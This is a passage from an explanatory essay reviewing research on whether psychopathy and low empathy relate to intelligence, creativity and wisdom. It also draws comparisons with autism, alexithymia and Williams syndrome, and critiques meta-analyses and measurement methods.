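Effects are larger in questionnaire studies. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies of 5,328 people outside clinics and prisons and found a correlation of *r* = −0.347 between psychopathy and affective empathy. That is about 12 percent of shared variance and converts to a *g* of roughly −0.74, nearly twice the figure from the larger meta-analysis. As with emotional intelligence and creativity, part of the correlation probably comes from people rating themselves on both traits, especially since one questionnaire covers callousness and the other covers caring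 about people.

Tests with right and wrong answers avoid this problem, at least for cognitive empathy. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of 7,463 people who had to work out what someone was thinking or feeling, for example from a story, a film or a photograph of the eyes. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (*r* = −0.126, under 2 percent of shared variance). The result was about the same whether researchers measured psychopathy by clinical rating or by questionnaire, and whether the task concerned thoughts or emotions.

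This fits poorly with Cleckley's comparison to colour-blindness. A colour-blind person can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, but will fail a test that uses unfamiliar patterns of coloured dots. If people high in psychopathy were similarly blind to emotion, they should do very badly at recognising emotions in strangers' faces and new stories, but they generally don't.

The evidence on recognising emotions in faces is mixed. Song and colleagues left out tests of basic facial expressions but cite an earlier meta-analysis by Dawel and colleagues, which found that people with psychopathic traits were worse at recognising emotions in general, not just fear or sadness. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, showed 227 British adults moving faces expressing ten emotions and found no significant relation between psychopathic traits and how well people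 recognised the emotions. A study of that size would miss a correlation of −0.126 about half the time, so the result is evidence against a large deficit but not a slight one.

Utanğaç and Lander also measured empathy in two ways, with a questionnaire and a photograph test. In the test, people looked at 40 photographs, chose which of four words described the state of the person shown, and rated how strongly they empathised. People with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy lower on the questionnaire, but they were no worse at choosing the right word. Their affective empathy was lower by both methods, but the photograph test also relied on self-ratings for this, because there is no correct answer to how much a person feels.

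The 178 prisoners in Radecki and colleagues' study came from a sample of 804 men in American prisons who had PCL-R ratings and filled in an empathy questionnaire. The men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R reported less concern for unfortunate people than the 289 men who scored 20 or less. They also reported taking other people's perspectives less often, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for concern. Radecki and colleagues note that the concern scale measures sympathy, although many psychologists treat it as a measure of affective empathy. The result therefore reflects how much the men said they cared about other people more than how much they shared their emotions.

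### Does the checklist identify people with low empathy?

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that people with high psychopathy scores differ from others in their capacity for empathy. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025) reviewed 66 studies, with 5,711 participants, that had measured psychopathy with Hare's checklists and tested either empathy or the recognition of emotion. Of the 1,672 effects reported in these studies, 1,490 (89 percent) were not statistically significant.

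American parole boards have used the checklist to help decide who leaves prison, and it has played a part in death penalty cases. In The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About 'Psychopaths'?*, Larsen argues that courts and prisons should stop using it. The forensic psychologist Henry Richards responds in the same article that Larsen overlooks a lot of nuance and offers no convincing alternative explanation of why a few people commit so many crimes. Those may be fair complaints about the book Larsen was promoting, but they don't explain 1,490 null results. No one seems to have published a direct reply to the review.

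A null result can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. As a rough calculation, suppose that the average study, with about 87 participants, compared two equal groups. The standard error of the observed *g* would be about 2/√87, or 0.21, and the observed gap would have to be about twice that, 0.43, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Slightly less than half of such studies would detect a true gap of 0.40, and only about a sixth would detect one of 0.22.

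| True difference | Tests expected to be significant | Number out of 1,672 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | About 80 |
| *g* = −0.22 | 17% | About 280 |
| *g* = −0.40 | 45% | About 750 |
| *Found in the review* | *11%* | *182* |

The review's figure of 89 percent null results falls between the figures we would expect from no difference and from the small deficit in cognitive empathy. A true gap of about 0.16 on every test would produce it. The calculation is therefore strong evidence against a gap of 0.40 on every kind of test in these samples. Still, 89 percent is weaker evidence against a deficit than it sounds, because even a gap of 0.40 would have produced 55 percent nulls.

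Larsen and colleagues also argue that if an effect is real, studies with more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting it, should find it more often. But in the review, only about 11 percent of results in high-powered studies were significant, compared to 19 percent in low-powered ones. This suggests that some of the positive findings in small studies are flukes, or that researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result. Another possibility is that the bigger studies reported more side comparisons in which nobody expected a difference.

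Counting significant results is a weak method, though. If ten studies of 87 people each found a gap of 0.30, none of the results would be significant on its own, so a count would show ten nulls, but together they would be very strong evidence of a difference. The 1,672 effects, an average of 25 per study, also overlap, because many studies report a total score alongside its subscales, or report fear, sadness and happiness separately. A study that reports 100 comparisons counts fifty times as much as one that reports two, however many people took part in each. Since most of the tests may have been about understanding emotion and not sharing it, the fairer comparison could be with 17 percent.

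Larsen and colleagues know that pooling effect sizes would normally be better. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, they decided against it because more than a third of the studies reported incomplete statistics and more than a fifth of the results were missing. A meta-analysis would have had to omit or guess roughly half the data. These gaps are also a good reason to distrust the pooled estimates, since researchers are more likely to leave out numbers when they find no effect.

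The choice of comparison group also matters. Many of these studies compare prisoners who have high PCL-R scores with other prisoners. If antisocial groups have lower cognitive empathy, as Campos and colleagues found, both groups of prisoners could score equally on empathy tests but below the general public. This would count as a null result in the review. It would suggest that PCL-R scores don't distinguish prisoners by their empathy, but it wouldn't establish that people with psychopathy have normal empathy.

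Radecki and colleagues' study is useful because it used the PCL-R on far more people than the average study in the review, and it found less concern for others among the men with high scores. The prisoners rated themselves, which is a weakness, though a man who wanted to make a good impression would presumably have claimed more concern. The review makes a strong case against inferring a lack of empathy from a person's PCL-R score, but a much weaker one against a modest average difference in concern for others.

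### Able to understand, but less inclined to

Clinicians who interview people with high psychopathy scores often come away convinced that these people have no empathy, but tests mostly fail to confirm it. Larsen and colleagues suspect that the clinicians are wrong, though they also accept that some of the tests are poor. A third possibility is that the tests measure something different from what clinicians notice. In an emotion test, people are asked to work out what someone is feeling. A person who can do this but seldom bothers would pass the test and still seem cold in conversation.

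*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* also distinguishes failing to show a normal emotional response from being unable to have one. In most earlier experiments, researchers had only asked people to watch pictures while they recorded their reactions.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a 2013 study in which Meffert and colleagues scanned participants' brains while they watched a film of a hand being hurt, watched it again while imagining what the person felt, and finally had the same things done to their own hands. When people with psychopathy simply watched, their brain activity overlapped less with their response to their own pain than it did in the comparison group. When they tried to imagine the other person's pain, the overlap was similar to the comparison group's.

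If that reading is right, part of even the deficit in affective empathy comes from attention or motivation, and instructions can reduce it. But brain activity is an indirect sign of what people feel or understand, and another experiment suggests otherwise. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) found that people with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion, even when imagining someone else in pain. Summaries of brain research on psychopathy can also mislead. Larsen reports in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* that 64 percent of the results in 38 studies of brain structure were null, while reviews of the field mentioned null results only 9 percent of the time on average.

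Drayton and colleagues (2018) tested prisoners with a task that measures behaviour instead. A cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls, some of which may be behind its back. Participants say how many dots either they or the figure can see. *EEG correlates of egocentric and altercentric biases in forensic cases* explains that most people are slower to report their own count when the figure sees a different number, as if they couldn't help taking its point of view. Prisoners high in psychopathy showed less of this interference, but they could take the figure's view when the task required it. *Patterns of multiple brain network activation in dot perspective task* adds that the effect was related to the prisoners' number of criminal convictions.

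*A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes a dispute about what this task measures. The figure may only draw attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would. In that case, the prisoners were less distractible, and the result isn't evidence about how they understand other minds. Counting dots is also very different from noticing that a friend is hurt. Still, research on children using more realistic material has suggested something similar. *Thinking about Others' Minds* summarises evidence that boys with conduct problems and callous traits have the basic ability to understand what others think and feel, but use it less.

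The difference between ability and habit would also explain Utanğaç and Lander's results. On a questionnaire, people mostly report what they usually do, while a test measures what they can do when they try. The ability is what matters for deciding what intelligence or creativity requires, and people high in psychopathy have most of it. The habit may matter more for getting along with other people, since no one in a real conversation tells you to think about how the other person feels.

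### How much emotion is missing?

Cleckley described psychopaths as having little emotion of any kind, and Larsen (2022) argues that many later theories assumed, without good reason, that they have none. These theories predicted that psychopaths would be unable to make moral judgements, but a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 people found only subtle differences. Larsen proposes instead that psychopaths have less of certain emotions, such as a weaker fear response, and correspondingly small differences in moral judgement.

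The PCL-R fits this view better than Cleckley's. Shallow emotion raises a person's score, but so do being easily bored and poor control of behaviour, which often means a quick temper. A person with no emotions would therefore have trouble reaching the maximum score.

Experiments haven't found a general absence of emotion in people with psychopathy either. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* combined eight studies and found almost no correlation between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness (*r* = −0.01). This is weak evidence because the studies used tasks as different as naming emotions, learning to fear a signal and playing gambling games, and opposite effects may have cancelled out. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, psychopathic offenders who watched violent scenes had stronger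 responses than healthy people in several brain regions, including the insula. The offenders were clearly not indifferent to the scenes, but the scans can't distinguish distress from excitement or something else.

People with psychopathy therefore can't be used to test whether intelligence or creativity needs felt or functional emotion, because they have goals they care about and emotions that help or hinder them in pursuing those goals. They can be used to test whether either ability needs affective empathy, but the label alone doesn't show that a person lacks it. A prisoner with a PCL-R score of 32 may feel more for other people than someone without psychopathy does. Anyone who wants to use such a person as a counterexample has to measure how they respond to other people's distress, separately from whether they lie, steal or lose their temper.

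## Are people low in empathy less intelligent or less creative?

Most researchers who study this question measure psychopathy, which is only a rough guide to how much empathy someone has. People with more psychopathic traits score very slightly lower on intelligence tests and about the same on tests of creativity. Some still make ruinous decisions. People with autism, alexithymia or Williams syndrome have different strengths and weaknesses in understanding and sharing emotion, so studying them helps separate effects that occur together in psychopathy.

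### The brilliant psychopath

Mètode's *Hannibal Lecter* describes how popular culture has portrayed psychopaths as highly intelligent, calm and ruthless since the film *The Silence of the Lambs* (1991). The idea also has a respectable source in Cleckley, who included "good 'intelligence'" in his list of 16 characteristics of psychopaths. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* argues, however, that he mostly meant a show of intellectuality, not real ability. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) adds that some researchers doubt whether his patients were typical.

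Two large meta-analyses found that people with higher psychopathy scores tend to be very slightly less intelligent, contrary to the popular image of the brilliant psychopath. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, found a correlation of *r* = −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy scores. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which drew on 143 studies, found *r* = −0.075 among 34,253 people. It found no significant relation between intelligence and the other two "dark triad" traits, Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation) and narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration).

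Some psychopaths should be brilliant, but a slightly smaller share than in the general population. A correlation of −0.075 between psychopathy and IQ means that someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy has an expected IQ about one point below average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 in 1,000 people who are two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have an IQ over 130, compared to 23 in 1,000 people overall.

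Researchers often divide Hare's checklist into four parts, called facets, which relate to intelligence in different ways that the total score doesn't show. Kavish and colleagues examined these facets in 292 London men who had taken intelligence tests at age 8 and were rated for psychopathy at 48.

| Facet | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | London men |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (charm, grandiosity, manipulation) | *r* = 0.14 | No association |
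| Affective (callousness, shallow emotion, lack of remorse) | *r* = −0.16 | Weak negative association |
| Lifestyle (impulsiveness, irresponsibility) | Negative, not significant | Weak negative association on most measures |
| Antisocial (rule-breaking, crime) | Negative, not significant | Weak negative association |

The affective facet is the most relevant to empathy, and it is more strongly linked to lower intelligence than psychopathy as a whole is. Even so, a correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variance and corresponds to about two and a half fewer IQ points for each standard deviation increase in callousness. The estimate also comes from a small number of studies. The London results make it less likely that a reckless adult life, through drug use or head injuries, explains the whole link, because the boys took their intelligence tests 40 years before they were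 rated for psychopathy.

Scores for callousness and for the interpersonal facet may correlate with intelligence in opposite directions partly because of how raters assign them. An articulate man can talk about his remorse more convincingly in an interview, which would lower his callousness score, and he may also seem more charming, which would raise his interpersonal score. Nobody has shown that this happens.

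### What can a correlation near zero rule out?

Callous people don't do much worse on IQ tests, which is good evidence that general intelligence in humans doesn't depend heavily on sharing other people's feelings. But a small correlation can also result from studying too narrow a range of people. If psychopathy and intelligence correlated at −0.30 in the whole population, the correlation would be about −0.16 in a sample with only half the usual spread of psychopathy scores.

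One result in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* suggests that this could matter. Seven research groups supplied original data on 966 people, most of them offenders or patients. Psychopathy and intelligence correlated at about −0.1 within most of the datasets, but at −0.32 when all the people were combined. This may be because each sample had a narrow range, or because the samples differed from each other. If the patients at one hospital are both more psychopathic and less intelligent than the prisoners in another study, combining the two groups will produce a negative correlation even if neither group has one on its own. The figure from well over a hundred samples is therefore more believable than the one from seven, though it may somewhat understate the relationship.

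Studying prisoners can also distort the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence. If low intelligence and high psychopathy each make a man more likely to end up in prison, intelligent prisoners will tend to be more psychopathic than other prisoners, because low intelligence doesn't explain why they are there. This would push the correlation among prisoners upwards and could hide a negative one in the general population.

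Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero would not settle whether some empathy is necessary. In a city at sea level, small differences in the amount of oxygen in the air don't predict who will be healthy, but nobody there could live without oxygen. Similarly, intelligence might require a small amount of empathy that nearly everyone has, including most people with high psychopathy scores. Testing this would require studying people with practically no empathy.

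### Emotional intelligence

Psychopathic traits are more closely linked to emotional intelligence than to IQ. Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues, in *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence* (2018), pooled 13 studies in which 2,401 people took the MSCEIT, the test with scored answers. People with more psychopathic traits tended to score lower (*r* = −0.21, 95 percent confidence interval −0.30 to −0.12), and the two measures shared about 4 percent of their variance.

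The correlation depended heavily on how researchers measured psychopathy. When Megías and colleagues left out the four studies that used Hare's checklist, it became −0.28. If all the studies count about equally, those four must have averaged only about −0.05. This resembles the many null results that Larsen and colleagues found with Hare's checklists. The systematic review *The Relationship Between the Three Models of Emotional Intelligence and Psychopathy* also describes one study of adults and one of adolescents that found no link using versions of the checklist.

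Prisoners may all have fairly low emotional intelligence, which would leave little variation for checklist scores to correlate with. *Relationship between psychopathic traits and ability emotional intelligence* (Gómez-Leal, Megías-Robles and colleagues, 2022) reports that 63 male prisoners had low emotional intelligence scores as a group. Within that group, those with lower scores tended to describe themselves as more callous on a psychopathy questionnaire, so some link can appear among prisoners when researchers measure callousness separately.

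The missing emotional skill is harder to identify. The MSCEIT tests both understanding emotions and managing them, for example by choosing a good way to respond to an upset friend. A callous person may know exactly how the friend feels and still prefer a low-scoring answer. Megías and colleagues recommend studying the test's four branches separately. Until researchers do so on a large scale, the total score can't distinguish poor understanding from different priorities.

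### Creative, or only confident?

The best evidence on creativity is a set of three meta-analyses by Lebuda, Figura and Karwowski (2021), one for each dark trait, with between 20 and 25 studies in each. Creativity correlated at 0.15 with narcissism and 0.06 with Machiavellianism, and had no significant relation to psychopathy. As Michels explains in *Relationships between the Dark Triad Personalities (Psychopathy, Narcissism, and Machiavellianism) and Creativity* (2022), the results depended on the kind of measure:

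| Measure of creativity | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Performance on tasks | None | None | Positive, but weaker |
| Achievements and activities | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Opinion of one's own creativity | None | Positive, but weaker | Positive |

People high in narcissism may be slightly better at coming up with ideas, but they may also think much more highly of the ideas they have. In Jonason (2017), *The Dark Triad traits and individual differences in self-reported and other-rated creativity*, 402 people listed uses for everyday objects, and four judges scored the answers. People high in narcissism said that they were more creative than most, but the judges rated them as less creative. However, in a study of 559 Chinese students, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *The bright and dark personality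 correlates of creative potentials*, found that narcissism predicted originality, although dark traits as a whole mattered much less than openness to experience.

Self-flattery explains the results for psychopathy less well. People with more psychopathic traits did not consider themselves unusually creative, yet they reported more creative activities and achievements. They may have invented some of the achievements, since deceitfulness is part of the definition of psychopathy. But boldness and indifference to criticism might also help someone perform on stage or keep submitting a manuscript after many rejections. Researchers would have to check the reported achievements against independent records to tell which explanation is right.

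The lack of a relation between psychopathy and performance on creative tasks suggests that callousness has little effect on people's ability to produce ideas. However, these tasks rarely require insight into people, so the results are more relevant to inventing gadgets than to writing novels. Most participants in such research are also ordinary volunteers with only moderately psychopathic traits.

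### Original ways to do harm

Jonason also asked the judges how harmful the ideas were. People high in Machiavellianism and men high in psychopathy suggested more harmful uses for innocent objects. Outside the laboratory, malevolent creativity includes bullying, elaborate frauds and terrorism.

*Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) describes a test in which people think of ways to take revenge. In one scenario, a neighbour promises you money for helping to renovate a flat, then insists you imagined the offer. Researchers count the ideas that are both harmful and at least moderately original. Another common method is a questionnaire about how often people have ideas such as new ways to punish someone.

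Dark traits correlate moderately to strongly with scores on the questionnaire, but the correlations shrink or vanish when judges rate the originality of people's ideas. According to Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues, most of the questionnaire's items measure malice better than originality. Callous people apparently think about hurting others more often, but they aren't necessarily more inventive about it.

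People who are good at thinking of ordinary ideas tend to be good at thinking of harmful ones too. *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?* (Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2020) reports that 105 students' scores on the revenge task rose with the number of ideas they had on a conventional creativity test, how antagonistic their personalities were and how angry they felt at the start, with each factor contributing separately. *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity* (Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg, 2026) reports that narcissism and past malevolent behaviour predicted 248 students' malevolent creativity scores, but the full statistical model, which also included psychopathy, explained only 9 percent of the variation.

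Nearly all of this research concerns people who have not committed serious crimes. *Personality Traits as Predictors of Malevolent Creative Ideation in Offenders* (Szabó, Körmendi and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. It used questionnaires filled in by 130 men in a Romanian maximum-security prison. Machiavellianism predicted how often the men thought of ways to hurt people, and psychopathy did not significantly improve the prediction. This is weak evidence that psychopathy doesn't matter. Answers to the four questions on psychopathy were so inconsistent with each other that they would have hidden much of any real relationship. Psychopathy also overlaps with Machiavellianism, so any contribution from psychopathy may have been attributed to Machiavellianism.

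Szabó and colleagues expected violent offenders to have more malevolent ideas than other prisoners. Instead, the violent men scored slightly lower on thoughts of hurting people, averaging 3.4 out of 24 compared to 4.7, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The study had no comparison group outside prison, so it can't show whether criminals are unusually creative at causing harm.

Malevolent creativity shows that creativity doesn't require kindness, because an original and effective fraud meets the standard definition of creativity. But it is weak evidence that creativity doesn't require emotional understanding, since a fraudster has to know what will make the victim trusting, and a bully has to know what will humiliate. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues cite research in which people with lower emotional intelligence had more malevolent ideas, even in neutral situations. However, people who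 manage their own anger badly might suggest revenge more often without being any better at planning it.

### Clever people who ruin their own lives

Cleckley's list also included poor judgement, failure to learn from experience and failure to follow any life plan. The patients in *The Mask of Sanity* could often discuss a hypothetical problem sensibly, but they threw away jobs, marriages and money for very little. They resemble EVR, the accountant whose IQ stayed high after brain surgery while his life fell apart. But Cleckley worked largely with psychiatric patients. A callous but prudent person was unlikely to become one of them, so his cases can't show that callousness usually leads to ruin.

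To find out what goes wrong, the psychologist David Lykken (1957) had people learn a sequence of lever presses in which some wrong choices brought an electric shock. The participants who best fitted Cleckley's description learned the sequence about as well as the others, but were worse at avoiding the errors that brought a shock. Lykken thought they had too little anxiety to learn from the punishment. Schmauk (1970) repeated the experiment with different punishments and found that similar participants learned to avoid mistakes well only when the punishment was one they cared about, losing money.

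Joseph Newman, Mark Patterson and David Kosson (1987) tested whether psychopathic prisoners would stop playing a card game once they began to lose. Players turned over up to 100 cards and won or lost the same small sum on each. Nine of the first ten cards won, and each further set of ten contained one fewer winning card, until the last ten all lost. A player who stopped after 40 or 50 cards would be ahead by 20 times the stake, while one who played to the end would be behind by ten times. Psychopathic prisoners played for too long. In another version, everyone saw a running record of their wins and losses and had to wait five seconds before the next card, and the psychopathic prisoners then stopped at about the same time as the other prisoners.

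If the prisoners had been unable to use information about losses, a five-second wait should not have helped. Newman argues that people with psychopathy concentrate so narrowly on a reward that they overlook other information unless something makes them pause. Similarly, there is evidence that they can imagine other people's pain when asked, but do so less readily on their own. The forced delay made the prisoners more prudent without making them more anxious, as far as anyone knows, which shows that a simple rule can have some of the effects that people credit to emotion.

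Studies of psychopathy using the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game on which EVR did badly, have had inconsistent results. Schmitt, Brinkley and Newman (1999) found no relation between psychopathy and prisoners' choices of deck, but Mitchell and colleagues (2002) found that psychopathic men chose more often from the bad decks. If a lack of emotion caused poor judgement in psychopathy, as it supposedly did in EVR, the task should distinguish psychopathic people from others more reliably. Psychopathic men don't always act with cold calculation either. Koenigs and colleagues (2010) found that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety were more likely than others to refuse an unfair share of some money, even though refusing left them with nothing.

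Impulsiveness explains many bad decisions more simply than callousness does. Both traits raise a person's psychopathy score, but a person can have one without the other. Cleckley's patients are therefore better evidence that a high IQ does not guarantee good judgement than that good judgement needs empathy.

### Autism and reading other people

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and usually involves repetitive behaviour or intense, narrow interests. Many autistic people have trouble working out what others think and feel, but can be very upset by someone's distress once they notice it. Psychopathy shows nearly the opposite pattern. In a study of boys aged 9 to 16 by Alice Jones and colleagues (2010), those with psychopathic tendencies could take another person's perspective but reported caring less about people who were hurt. Autistic boys had difficulty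 doing this, but reported similar concern for people who were hurt to other boys.

Autism therefore provides a better test of whether intelligence requires emotional understanding. The average IQ of autistic people is not very informative, because scores vary enormously between individuals and depend on the test. Among autistic eight-year-olds with available scores in US monitoring, nearly four in ten have an IQ of 70 or below. But Michelle Dawson and colleagues (2007) found that 38 autistic children averaged around the 26th percentile on a standard IQ test and the 56th on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract patterns that requires no talking. Difficulty with language or with an unfamiliar examiner may hide some of their ability.

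People can be relatively poor at reading emotions and still have above-average intelligence. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2001) asked people to choose words for the mental states shown in 36 photographs of eyes. A group of 15 autistic men, whose average IQ was 115, got about 22 right, compared with 26 for a general-population group and 9 expected from random guessing. The men could therefore read emotions, but less well than the general-population group.

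An earlier study by the same laboratory included a professor of mathematics with Asperger syndrome, then the name for a form of autism without delayed language. He had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, but did poorly on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes. The most original work in mathematics evidently doesn't require normal skill at reading faces. He may have understood emotion better in conversation or in books, which offer more clues.

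Research on creativity in autism is mixed. Pennisi and colleagues (2021) reviewed this research, including meta-analyses of their own, and found that autistic people tended to produce fewer and less varied ideas but did not show a similar weakness in originality. *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?* measured autistic traits in 100 adults without a diagnosis and found that they predicted neither creative achievement nor divergent thinking. It also cites Swedish register data in which autistic people were less likely than others to work in creative professions. That may reflect how hard it is for many autistic people to get any job, especially in fields where work comes through personal contacts.

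The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. He called this the "double empathy problem." Tests of emotional understanding mostly use non-autistic faces and score answers by what non-autistic people agree on, so an autistic person's low score could partly reflect unfamiliarity with non-autistic expressions. A non-autistic person might do just as badly on a test built around autistic people's expressions.

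Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this idea by having people pass a story along a chain. In a 2020 experiment, autistic chains preserved the story as well as non-autistic ones, while chains that mixed the two groups lost more of it, as Milton would predict. In a larger study of 311 people, published in 2025, the mixed chains did as well as the others. The later result is evidence against a general mismatch between the groups, though both experiments suggest that autistic people communicate better than their reputation implies. But retelling a story is a different skill from noticing that someone is hurt. If Milton is right, the gifted mathematician understood more about emotion than the test showed, which makes his case a weaker counterexample than it first seems.

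### Alexithymia

Some of the emotional difficulties associated with autism may come from alexithymia, which is trouble identifying and describing one's own feelings. Someone with alexithymia may notice a tight chest and a churning stomach but not know whether this is fear, anger or hunger. About one adult in ten scores high on the usual questionnaire. In a meta-analysis by Kinnaird and colleagues (2019), about half of autistic people scored high, compared with 5 percent of people in comparison groups. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned people's brains while someone close to them was in pain, and found that weaker responses in the insula were associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself.

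Alexithymia is also different from psychopathy. *The Relationship Between the Three Models of Emotional Intelligence and Psychopathy* reports that, among 439 male prisoners, those with psychopathy said they paid less attention to their feelings than the comparison group did, but were clearer about what the feelings were. These were self-ratings, so the prisoners with psychopathy may have been overconfident. Self-report is also a problem for measuring alexithymia, because the questionnaire asks people about feelings they find hard to identify.

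Many autistic adults in this research have both alexithymia, which is trouble understanding one's own emotions, and a normal or high IQ, so alexithymia is compatible with general intelligence. Its effect on creativity is harder to test. The psychiatrists who first described alexithymia listed a lack of fantasy as one of its features, and a preference for practical, outward-looking thought still counts as a symptom on the usual questionnaire. A negative correlation with creativity could therefore come partly from how alexithymia is defined. People with alexithymia also have emotions that affect their bodies and choices, so studying them can't show how someone without emotion would think.

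### Williams syndrome

Psychopathy raises the question of whether people can be intelligent with little feeling for others, and Williams syndrome raises the reverse question. People with Williams syndrome are often exceptionally friendly and concerned about others, but their average IQ is around 55 to 60. The loss of about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7 causes the syndrome. Many people with it talk fluently and approach strangers without hesitation, yet have great difficulty copying a simple pattern of blocks.

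Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan (2000) compared children with Williams syndrome to children with Prader-Willi syndrome, another genetic condition that lowers IQ. When an adult pretended to have hurt her knee, the children with Williams syndrome showed more concern, but they did no better on tasks that required working out what someone else believed. A person can evidently feel strong concern for others while having trouble understanding their thoughts, which is one reason people with Williams syndrome are vulnerable to exploitation.

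Strong affective empathy is therefore not sufficient for high general intelligence, or even for good cognitive empathy. But Williams syndrome is not evidence that warmth makes people less intelligent, because the missing genes affect many parts of the body and brain, and their loss could change either trait without changing the other.

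## Does wisdom require emotional understanding?

EVR and many of Cleckley's patients were intelligent but ran their lives badly, so if emotion is necessary for anything, wisdom is a good candidate. This is hard to test because psychologists disagree about what wisdom is, and some count compassion as part of it, which makes wise people compassionate by definition.

### Where emotion enters the definitions

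Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom only since about 1990. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) found almost as many definitions as research teams. The table below compares five definitions. One of them, from *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022), combines parts of the others. Several of the five involve metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

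| Account | What wisdom is | Role of emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin model (Paul Baltes and others) | Expert knowledge about life, including its uncertainty and people's different values | Something to know about |
| Balance theory (Robert Sternberg) | Using knowledge for the common good by balancing different people's interests, now and later | None named, but the balancing requires knowing what people care about |
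| Three-dimensional model (Monika Ardelt) | A personality that is thoughtful, reflective and compassionate | Compassion is one of the three dimensions |
| Common model (Igor Grossmann and others, 2020) | Morally grounded reasoning that takes several perspectives and recognises the limits of one's knowledge | Concern for the common good, which need not be a feeling |
| Integrative model (Glück and Weststrate) | Knowledge, metacognition and self-reflection, combined with open-mindedness, concern for others and control of one's emotions | Concern and calm allow people to use what they know |

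Ardelt and the Berlin group also disagree about whether wisdom has to belong to a person. As Dong and colleagues explain, the Berlin approach allows a religious text or a piece of advice to be wise. Ardelt thinks a truth someone grasps only intellectually remains theoretical knowledge, and that wisdom comes from experiencing it. On that view, a counsellor who had never grieved could give a widow excellent advice without being wise about grief. Some people use the word this way, but this usage makes experience necessary by definition and leaves open whether lacking it makes someone's advice worse.

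### Scores that already include compassion

In Ardelt's wisdom questionnaire, 13 of the 39 items belong to the compassionate dimension, according to *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013). Someone who got the lowest mark on those 13 and full marks on the rest would average 3.67 out of 5. When researchers find that people with high scores are also compassionate, this is partly because the questionnaire counts compassion towards the score.

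The items don't measure compassion very well either. Ten of the 13 express contempt for other people or lack of interest in them, and people gain points by disagreeing. One example is "I am annoyed by unhappy people who just feel sorry for themselves." A person with no emotions could honestly disagree with this and be scored as compassionate.

The same problem affects research on wise people's values. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, scores on Ardelt's questionnaire correlated significantly with six kinds of personal value, but scores on three of the other wisdom measures correlated with none. A researcher who used only Ardelt's questionnaire would conclude that wisdom and values are closely linked.

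Glück and Weststrate include concern for others in their model partly because non-experts mention it when they describe wise people, and because earlier models include it. That is good evidence of what people mean by "wise", but not good evidence that a person without such concern would make worse decisions. Their more substantial argument is that someone who reasons well about a stranger's divorce in a laboratory may not do so during their own, unless they can stay calm, open-minded and sympathetic under stress.

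Wisdom plausibly requires emotional control in humans, but only someone with strong emotions needs to control them. Wisdom may also require concern for others, because a clever adviser without it might settle every dispute in their own favour. That concern wouldn't have to involve sharing anyone's feelings.

### Scoring the reasoning instead

In the Berlin group's test, participants think aloud about a problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and say what someone could consider and do. Trained raters score the answers for knowledge, attention to context, tolerance of different values and awareness of uncertainty. Participants do not rate their own compassion.

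Glück and colleagues gave this test and three questionnaires to people in Austria, some of whom had been nominated as wise by acquaintances. They also measured sympathetic concern for people in trouble, and asked participants how well they perceived and handled other people's emotions. Glück and Weststrate list the correlations:

| Wisdom measure | Sympathetic concern | Self-rated skill with others' emotions |
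|---|---|---|
| Ardelt's questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Berlin test (scored answers) | −0.01 | 0.27 |

Concern for others correlated with wisdom on all three questionnaires but not on the scored test. Raters scored the test for at most 94 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2, but a strong link is unlikely. Skill with other people's emotions correlated modestly with the test scores. This pattern suggests that wisdom is more closely related to understanding emotions than to sympathy, though participants rated their own skill.

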